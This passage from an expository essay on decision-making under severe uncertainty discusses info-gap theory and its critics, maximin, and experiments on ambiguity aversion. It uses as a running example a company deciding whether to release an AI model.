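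The draft also describes both methods as showing decision-makers the trade-offs without strictly ranking the options. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a persistent critic of info-gap, objects that Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust option. Both descriptions are accurate. Info-gap ranks the options once someone sets the requirement, but until then an analyst can only show how the ranking changes with the requirement. In the release example, the analysis would not settle whether the company should release the model until someone set the requirement.

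McInerney and colleagues used their model to compare expected utility with two rules that give more weight to the worst cases. The more robust strategies involved higher near-term investment.

### Several unknowns

When only one quantity is unknown, the best estimate may hardly matter. For example, with a requirement of +1, the company releases at an estimate of either 0.2% or 0.5%. But with two or more unknowns, the analyst has to compare errors of different kinds.

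Suppose a government is choosing between fast and slow cuts in emissions. Fast cuts meet its requirement unless clean energy costs over 40% more than estimated. Slow cuts meet it unless warming exceeds 3.9°C.

| Best estimate of warming | Cost errors allowed at each horizon | Horizon tolerated by fast cuts | Horizon tolerated by slow cuts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0°C | Same percentage as warming errors | 40% | 30% | Fast |
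| 2.7°C | Same percentage as warming errors | 40% | 44% | Slow |
| 3.0°C | Twice the percentage | 20% | 30% | Slow |

Each policy fails at the same point in all three rows. The choice of policy changes because the analyst either moves the estimate or decides that cost estimates are less reliable than warming estimates.

The shape of the uncertainty sets can also change which policy is more robust. Ben-Haim's lecture *The Optimizer's Curse* (2024) covers both fractional-error and ellipsoidal sets. Fractional-error sets allow every quantity to reach its limit at once, while ellipsoidal sets exclude those extreme combinations. Suppose one policy fails if a single error exceeds 1.2 units, and another fails if two errors add up to more than 2. If both errors can reach their limits together, the second policy tolerates a horizon of only 1, so the first is more robust. If the sets are circles, the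 second tolerates a horizon of about 1.41 and is more robust. Choosing a shape therefore requires judging whether large errors tend to occur together, as it did for the scientists who combined parameters in sea-level models.

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, shows how much a decision can depend on the estimate. An investor divides her money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. With circular uncertainty sets, she gets the most robust portfolio by dividing the money in proportion to how much each asset's estimated return exceeds 10. If the estimates are 16 and 14, she puts 60% in the first asset. If they are 20 and 15, she puts in two thirds, and if they are 15 and 20, only one third. If she has little confidence in her estimates, she has equally little reason to prefer one of these portfolios.

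### Near errors first

In all these examples, info-gap analysis picks the option whose nearest failure is furthest from the estimate. This is a good reason to choose that option if small errors are more likely than large ones. Doubling the scale for cost errors then means treating a 40% error in cost as about as believable as a 20% error in warming.

In a 2009 info-gap study of flood risk, Hall and Harvey stated this assumption openly, writing that values "become increasingly unlikely" as they diverge from the estimate. Sniedovich replied that Ben-Haim's theory contains no such assumption and is supposed to work without any judgment of likelihood. Hayes, Barry and colleagues reached a similar view in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013), after reviewing the method's use in ecology. They write that users bring in plausibility "in an ad hoc manner" that is incompatible with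 the theory's core premise (quoted in Sniedovich, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013).

A ranking of errors by likelihood contains much less information than a prior. An analyst can think a 10% error more likely than a 20% error without saying how much more likely, and she can't calculate an expected utility from the ranking alone. But if she rejects even the ranking, she needs some other reason to care most about the failure nearest her estimate.

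### Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Sniedovich proved that info-gap is a case of maximin, although Ben-Haim has presented it as radically different from earlier theories, partly because it needs no worst case. The proof treats the decision as a game against an adversary called Nature.

1. The chooser names an option together with a margin of error.
2. Nature picks the worst value of the unknown within that margin.
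3. If the option still meets the requirement, the chooser's payoff is the margin she named. If it doesn't, her payoff is zero.
4. Under maximin, she names the pair with the highest guaranteed payoff. This is the most robust option together with its robustness.

Suppose the AI company requires a value of at least +1. If it names "release, 0.7 percentage points", Nature can raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.2% to at most 0.9%. Releasing is then worth exactly 1, which meets the requirement, so the company's payoff is 0.7. If it names 0.8, Nature picks 1%, releasing falls short of the requirement, and the payoff is zero. Holding never meets the requirement, so its payoff is always zero, and the company releases. Sniedovich's *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011) gives a shorter proof in which the payoff for failure is minus infinity.

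The proof is correct, and some users of info-gap accept the connection. Wintle and colleagues, quoted in another of Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), wrote that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy". But the payoffs in Sniedovich's game are margins of error, while the company's payoffs are utilities. Under plain maximin applied to those utilities, it would hold.

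Ben-Haim answers that an observer can always represent one method's choice as the other's after the fact, but that people using the two methods start from different information and can choose differently. A company that believes the probability of catastrophe could be as high as 5% holds under maxmin expected utility, whatever result it needs. Under info-gap with a requirement of +1, it releases. An observer could explain the release by supposing that the company's range stopped at 0.9%, but the company's actual range extends to 5%. Ben-Haim thinks people facing severe uncertainty often know what they need better than they know how wrong they could be, which would make a requirement easier to defend than a worst case.

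### The charge that info-gap is local

Sniedovich's more damaging criticism is that info-gap ignores severe uncertainty, because it replaces the whole range of possibilities with a poor estimate and its surroundings. He proves that the result does not depend on the size of that range, provided that the range extends a little beyond the errors the best option tolerates. In the release example, the limit is 0.9% whether the highest credible probability is 2% or 50%. Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, identifies info-gap's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", an established measure of local robustness that dates from about 1960.

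Suppose policy A fails only if an unknown quantity exceeds its estimate by 10 to 11 units, and policy B fails whenever the excess is more than 12 units. A government using info-gap analysis chooses B, although A works for every excess above 11. That choice would be reasonable if an excess above 12 were very unlikely, but a government that has no idea how wrong its estimate is cannot assume that.

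Ben-Haim replied in 2012 that Sniedovich had missed the point. An analyst can be confident over a wide range if she finds that an option tolerates very large errors, and should not be confident if it tolerates only small ones. She has to judge for herself whether the tolerance is large. Ben-Haim thinks the analysis is still useful when nobody knows the maximum error, since she then has no worst case to plan for.

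This reply explains why the analysis can be worth doing, but the analyst still has to judge likelihoods. The AI company learns that releasing is acceptable up to a probability of 0.9%, which is 4.5 times its estimate. To decide whether that margin is large, it has to consider how likely the true probability is to exceed 0.9%. The reply also doesn't resolve the case of policies A and B, where the most robust option has a large margin but may still be the worse choice.

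Sniedovich would prefer an analysis of the whole range. He points out that Hall and colleagues had only four strategies and 2,662 futures in their draft, so they could have checked every combination. Doing so would have shown where each strategy fails. But if different strategies failed in different futures, Hall and colleagues would still have needed a rule for choosing among them, such as comparing worst cases or counting successes.

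### When robustness tracks the probability of success

Ben-Haim has a further defence. He proves that in some problems the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, so a chooser can increase her chance of success without knowing what it is. He calls this the *proxy property*. It holds if three main conditions are met:

- the result depends on a single unknown number;
- as that number rises, the result either never improves or never gets worse;
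- neither the nested sets nor the true probabilities depend on which option she chooses.

He illustrates this with an animal looking for food. It has one unit of time left and can gather food at a known rate of 1 where it is. The rate at another site is estimated at 1.1, but this is very uncertain. The animal can move after 0.1 or 0.4 units of time. If it needs 0.9 units of food to survive, moving late works as long as the new site's rate is at least 0.83, while moving early works only if the rate is at least 0.89. Any rate high enough for moving early is also high enough for moving late, so moving late is at least as safe whatever the probabilities. An animal that trusted the estimate of 1.1 and tried to maximise its expected food intake would move early.

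The theorem is sound and useful here, but the best estimate and the nested sets are unnecessary because one can compare 0.83 with 0.89 directly. They are also unnecessary when the AI company requires 0, because holding is then certain to succeed whatever the error in the estimate.

Ben-Haim's more general theorem, in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014), covers problems in which the probabilities do depend on the option. It requires the nested sets to be "coherent" with the true distribution, which roughly means that they share some information with it. Suppose two investments have normally distributed returns, one with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the other with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The investor needs a return of at least 5.

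| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall tolerated, in units of return | 5 | 3 |
| Shortfall tolerated, in standard deviations | 1.25 | 3 |
| Probability of success | 89% | 99.9% |

The first investment looks more robust if she measures errors in units of return, although it is less likely to succeed. Robustness and probability agree if she uses standard deviations instead. Ben-Haim proves that this agreement holds for any family of distributions that she can rescale to a common form. She doesn't need to know the family, but she does need to know how the scale differs between the options, which is already information about probabilities.

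He acknowledges that many distributions do not fit a given family of sets, and asks how someone could choose suitable sets without knowing the distribution. He answers that animals and firms with unsuitable sets tend to die out or go bankrupt, so the survivors have suitable sets even if they don't know why. This could explain the habits of foragers and stockbrokers, who face similar choices many times. A government choosing an emissions path for the century has no such history of trial and error.

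Even when the theorem holds, maximising the chance of meeting a requirement can be a bad policy if failure is very harmful. Suppose the AI company thinks there is a 95% chance that the true probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is 50%. If the requirement is +1, releasing has a 95% chance of meeting it and holding has no chance, so the company releases. But its overall probability of catastrophe is about 2.6%, which gives releasing an expected utility of about −16.

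## Bets on Ellsberg's urn: measuring the probabilities people act on

A company or a government can adopt a decision rule deliberately. Economists have also studied how people choose when nobody gives them a rule, mostly by offering small bets and hiding some of the odds.

The best-known bet involves two urns. In the version that Kuzmics and colleagues ran with students in California, the known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The unknown urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow, in a mixture the experimenters kept secret. Each student could bet on white, green or yellow, but not red, and won $10 if a ball of that colour came out of its urn.

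Among students who heard only the basic instructions, 45% bet on white. No prior makes that the best bet, because either green or yellow must have at least a 50% chance and white has only 49%. In the usual version of the bet, the known urn is evenly split, so someone with a prior of exactly 50% could reasonably choose it. Kuzmics and colleagues made white slightly worse to rule this out.

Maxmin expected utility explains the choice. If a student's priors for green range from 30% to 70%, the worst-case chance is 30% for both green and yellow, so she prefers white.

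Daniel Ellsberg devised bets like this as evidence against Savage's consistency conditions. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people do not satisfy the conditions and do not want to. He thought nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from these people's choices, "even approximately or qualitatively", but he didn't think they were confused, because a simple decision rule could describe their choices.

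### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied the same year that a bettor could remove the unknown odds by letting a fair coin choose between green and yellow. As in Gilboa and Schmeidler's example, her chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains, which is better than the 49% chance on white. Someone who can toss a coin and keep to the result should therefore never bet on white, even under maxmin expected utility. Betting by the coin also fits a prior of 50% green, as the complete class theorem requires.

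Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether this argument persuades people. They gave some students a fourth option, in which someone else would toss a coin after the draw to decide whether the student bet on green or yellow. Some students also watched two short videos before choosing. One explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever colour is drawn. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the student has an ordinary bet on one of the two colours, with an unknown chance of winning. Both videos were accurate, and neither recommended a choice. Students who didn't have the coin option watched an extra video suggesting they imagine a coin.

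| Share of students betting on white | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No coin option | 45% | 58% |
| Coin option | 37% | 23% |

The rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance, and the evidence for the fall from 37% to 23% is borderline. The gap between 58% and 23% is much too large to be due to chance, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data.

The results fit the complete class argument fairly well when students could choose the coin and someone else would enforce the result. After both videos, 77% of these students made a choice consistent with a prior, and most of them took the coin. The other 23% bet on white although a better option was available, which neither expected utility nor the usual theories of ambiguity aversion can explain.

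When students could only imagine tossing a coin, 58% made a choice that fits no prior, even though they had just heard how to avoid doing so. One likely reason is that an imaginary toss isn't binding, so a student could still go back to white. Governments usually can't bind themselves either, so the fact that a government could have drawn lots doesn't show that its cautious choice fits a prior.

The 58% may not reflect a settled preference. Only 27% bet on white when they had no coin option and watched only the video that favoured the coin, so the choice depended heavily on which true description they heard. After the videos, 17% of the students without the coin option said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 3% of those who had it.

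### Matching probabilities

A bet on white shows that no single prior explains the choice, but it does little to identify which set of priors would. To learn more, experimenters measure a *matching probability*, the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as a bet that wins the same prize if an uncertain event occurs.

von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, did this with a survey panel in the Netherlands. They asked people to choose between €20 if the Amsterdam stock index rose over the next six months and €20 if a wheel of fortune with a 50% chance came up. If someone chose the stock bet, the next question offered a better wheel, and if she chose the wheel, the next one offered a worse wheel. Three or four choices were enough to locate her matching probability to within 10 percentage points or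 less. Both bets pay the same prize, so her attitude to ordinary risk doesn't affect the answer.

For someone with a single prior, an event's matching probability is the probability she assigns to it, so her matching probabilities for an event and its complement (the event not happening) add up to 100%.

Under maxmin expected utility, the matching probability of an event is its lowest probability in the set, because the person uses that probability to value a bet on the event. The matching probability of the complement is 100% minus the event's highest probability. The two answers therefore give both ends of the interval, as the investor's buying and selling prices did for the AI contract. The investor would answer 0.1% for an incident and 95% for no incident. These add up to 4.9 points less than 100%, which is the width of her interval.

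This works only if the experimenter knows that she follows maxmin expected utility. Under α-maxmin, where α is the weight on the worst case, the answers also depend on how pessimistic she is. If the event's probability ranges from *L* to *U*, then

matching probability of the event = α*L* + (1 − α)*U*

matching probability of the complement = α(1 − *U*) + (1 − α)(1 − *L*)

sum of the two = 1 − (2α − 1)(*U* − *L*)

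Suppose the answers are 30% for the event and 60% for its complement. They fit all of the following people, among others.

| α | Range of probabilities for the event | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% to 40% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 25% to 45% | 20 |
| 0.6 | 10% to 60% | 50 |

The midpoint is 35% in every row, so the answers identify the centre of the range but not its width. Answers about one event and its complement therefore can't separate α from the set of priors, just as the AI company's choices couldn't. If α is exactly one half, the answers add up to 100% however wide the range is, and the person looks like someone with a single prior.

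### Why three events help

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, proposed a method that uses three events, exactly one of which will happen. The experimenter measures the matching probability of each event and of its complement, and calculates two indices:

aversion = 1 − average for the events − average for the complements

insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (average for the complements − average for the events)

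If a person has a single prior, the probabilities of the three events add up to one, so they average one third, and those of the complements average two thirds. Both indices are then zero whatever the prior is. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how likely the person thinks each event is. This is essential outside the laboratory, where probabilities can't be found by counting balls. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) give that name to sets of events whose unknown probabilities cancel out in this way.

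Using three events lets the experimenter compare bets that have an average chance of one third with bets that have an average chance of two thirds, and see how strongly the person responds to the difference. The second index would be useless with only one event and its complement, because the list of events and the list of complements would be the same.

Suppose an official gives these answers about AI incidents in the coming year.

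| | Matching probability of the event | Matching probability of its complement |
|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 46% | 34% |
| A moderate incident at worst | 28% | 52% |
| A severe incident | 16% | 64% |
| Average | 30% | 50% |

Her aversion index is 1 − 0.3 − 0.5, or 0.2. For someone with a single prior, the two averages would differ by 1/3. Hers differ by only 0.2, so her insensitivity index is 1 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.4.

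We can use these indices to separate her attitude from her set of priors if we assume that she follows α-maxmin and that her range of probabilities is equally wide for each event. One such set gives 60% of the weight to a best estimate and lets the other 40% be split among the events in any way. The insensitivity index is then the width of the range, here 40 percentage points, and the aversion index is (2α − 1) times that width, so her α is 0.75. Her best estimates are 60%, 30% and 10%, and her probability for a severe incident ranges from 6% to 46%.

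The official's answers, taken together, don't fit pure maxmin expected utility. Under that rule, the lowest probability of "a moderate or severe incident" must be at least the sum of the lowest probabilities of each, here 28% + 16%, or 44%, but her matching probability for having either is only 34%. If she had answered only about a severe incident, her 16% and 64% would also have fitted the rule, with a range from 16% to 36%.

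The separation is only as reliable as the assumption about the ranges. If someone's range is narrow for familiar events and wide for unfamiliar ones, their insensitivity index would describe neither range.

### What a large survey found

Over 2,000 Dutch people took part in the stock-market survey, in up to six rounds between 2018 and 2021. Their average answers fail the same test as the official's. The average matching probability was 36% for a gain of more than 10% over six months, 36% for a loss of more than 5%, and only 42% for a bet that paid in either case. The last figure would be 72% if everyone had a single prior, and at least 72% if everyone followed maxmin expected utility. Peijnenburg (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, also rejected both maxmin and its optimistic opposite as accounts of people's choices.

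Some of the answers must have been mistakes. In a given round, 55% of the Dutch respondents gave at least one event a higher matching probability than a broader event that included it. For example, someone might prefer a bet on a gain of over 10% to a bet on any gain. No prior or set of priors can justify that ranking. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that people made such errors most often when they thought the two events had been about equally common in the past.

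To separate preferences from mistakes, they fitted a statistical model that allows for random errors. The average insensitivity index was still 0.58, while the average aversion index was only about 0.07 on the scale used for the official. If insensitivity measures the width of a range, these averages imply an α of about 0.56. That is close to 0.5, which gives the worst and best cases equal weight, and far from 1, the value in maxmin expected utility.

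But it's hard to believe that the average person has a range 58 percentage points wide for the stock market. People may be insensitive partly because they find probabilities difficult and treat many different chances as roughly even. The survey gives this some support, because the respondents who came closest to expected utility were the best educated and most numerate.

People also differ widely around these averages. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted their respondents into four groups, each with 20–30% of the sample. One was close to expected utility, one disliked unknown odds and one slightly preferred them. The fourth answered too erratically to reveal much about any attitude. People close to expected utility held the riskiest portfolios, and people who disliked unknown odds held the safest.

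In one round, respondents also bet on how warm the next winter would be. After allowing for measurement error, von Gaudecker and colleagues found that a person's aversion carried over completely from stocks to the climate. Insensitivity carried over less well and was higher for the climate. This fits the idea that α is a trait of the person, while the width of the range depends on the topic.

### Rare events and AI

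The Dutch survey asked about fairly common events, but the AI company's decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 1%, and people treat unlikely events differently. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) found that people were averse to ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses but favoured it for unlikely gains. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) warn against extending results from moderately likely events to rare ones. They offered bets on very unlikely events, with €300 at stake, and found that people gave those events too much weight.

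The Dutch results show how large the error could be. At the survey's median values, a person who thinks an event has a 25% chance gives it a matching probability of about 37%. If the same straight-line relationship held for rare events, her matching probability would be about 28% for an event she thought had a 1% chance, and about 29% for one she thought had a 5% chance. The line may well be wrong for rare events. But if it is even roughly right, a high matching probability for an AI catastrophe would not show that someone expected one. It would also hardly distinguish a person who favoured releasing the model from one who favoured holding it back.

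Baillon and Huang's method could measure beliefs about AI incidents that a neutral judge can confirm within a year or so, such as a model breaking into an outside company's systems. It can't measure beliefs about extinction directly, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. Researchers would have to ask about smaller disasters and then judge how much they can infer from the answers about beliefs on larger ones.

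The direction of the distortion also depends on whether the question involves a gain or a loss. People tend to favour ambiguity when an unlikely outcome is a gain and to avoid it when the outcome is a loss. A bet that pays out in a catastrophe makes the catastrophe an unlikely gain, whereas a regulator faces it as an unlikely loss. The same official could therefore seem bold in the bet and cautious at work without changing her mind about AI.

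### Letting people state an interval

A matching probability is a single number, even when the person has no exact number in mind. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) let people answer with a range instead. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes, such as two rectangles, and offered a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for betting on the larger one.

In each of 12 rounds, a student gave a matching probability, or a range, for a bet on the left shape and another for a bet on the right. If the experimenters chose one of these answers for payment, they drew a probability at random. If it was above her answer, the student received a lottery with that known chance of winning. If it was below, she received the bet on the shape. If it fell inside her range, she had an equal chance of getting either. In a third question, she chose the left bet, the right bet or a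 mixture of the two.

Expected utility fitted all three answers in 53% of rounds. In most of these, the student was either certain which shape was larger or thought the chances were exactly even. In another 41% of rounds, she gave at least one range. Only about 0.5% of rounds showed the pattern of maxmin expected utility, which is two exact answers that add up to less than 100%.

About 90% of the rounds with a range did not fit any of the common models based on a set of priors either. In those models, caution lowers the value of both bets, so even the upper ends of the two ranges can't add up to more than 100%. If a student said that each bet was worth between 40% and 60%, for example, the upper ends would add up to 120%. In the experiment, the sum averaged 126%.

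That answer makes sense under Bewley's rule, in which a person prefers one option to another only if all her priors agree. If her probability that the left shape is larger runs from 40% to 60%, she can't rank the left bet against a lottery whose chance of winning falls in that range, and likewise for the right bet. Under the rule, the four ends of the two ranges should average 50%, and in about half of the rounds with a range the average was within a percentage point of that. The experiment had no status quo to fall back on, so Halevy and colleagues adapted the rule by assuming that a student who could not rank two options would randomise. They caution that they did not design the experiment to test this theory.

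Minimax regret also predicts ranges, but they mean something different. Suppose a person who wants to minimize her maximum regret can take the bet, take a lottery with a known chance, or let a coin decide between them. She will choose the coin only when the lottery's chance falls in the middle third of her set of priors. A stated range of 40% to 60% would therefore imply a set from 20% to 80%, three times as wide as under Bewley's rule. So even when someone states an interval, an observer has to know her decision rule to work out her priors. Minimax regret did not fit 73% of the ranges that students gave. It can't explain any range wider than about 34 points, and in rounds where students gave a range, the average width was 27 points.

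Students probably didn't give ranges carelessly, since they took longer over choices that didn't fit the common models. The ranges also showed something a single number would have missed. Two rounds used shapes with almost the same areas, but one had a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles with different proportions. Students picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they gave ranges 32% of the time for the squares and 54% for the rectangles, where they had to compare both height and width.

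### Climate negotiators

Students' bets on shapes may tell us little about the people who make policy. Berger and Bosetti offered urn bets to 80 people at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, as reported in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* The participants came from 49 countries, and 43 were negotiators, including three heads of delegation. The others included academics and representatives of campaign groups and business. Each participant had a 1 in 50 chance of playing for real money, with a prize of €50.

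Participants compared an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls with three others, and could choose which colour to bet on.

| Alternative to the known urn | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| All red or all black, decided by a coin toss | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| One expert says all red, another says all black | 51% | 29% | 20% |

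Participants could choose the colour and could say they were indifferent, so no prior can explain a preference for the known urn in the first or last row. Berger and Bosetti found the same aversion to the unknown mixture in 70% of a separate group of 189 students. People who work with uncertain projections showed it too, but less often.

The urn with two experts most resembles the AI company's problem, except that each expert is certain. Half of the participants avoided this urn. If officials dislike expert disagreement in the same way, they may choose a more cautious AI policy than any expert's probabilities would support.

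The coin-toss urn tested whether participants avoided unknown odds because they had trouble with the arithmetic. Its chance of a win is 50%, the same as the known urn's. Of the 46 people who disliked the unknown mixture, 22 were indifferent between the known urn and the coin-toss urn, so they apparently could work out the odds and still disliked the unknown mixture. The other 24 treated two equal chances as different, so a mistake could still explain their aversion. Berger and Bosetti conclude that aversion to ambiguity does not necessarily come from an inability to calculate, which fits about half of the 46.

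A private bet for €50 also differs greatly from a decision made for a country. Governments make most of their decisions in groups, and Kuzmics and colleagues report that, in other experiments, people who discussed their choices in groups generally moved closer to ignoring ambiguity.

Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, tested a situation more like climate policy. Group members decided how much to contribute to a shared effort that would succeed only if they gave enough in total. People who follow maxmin expected utility should contribute more when they don't know the odds of success or how much effort it will take. But in a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain, hiding the odds did not change the average contribution.
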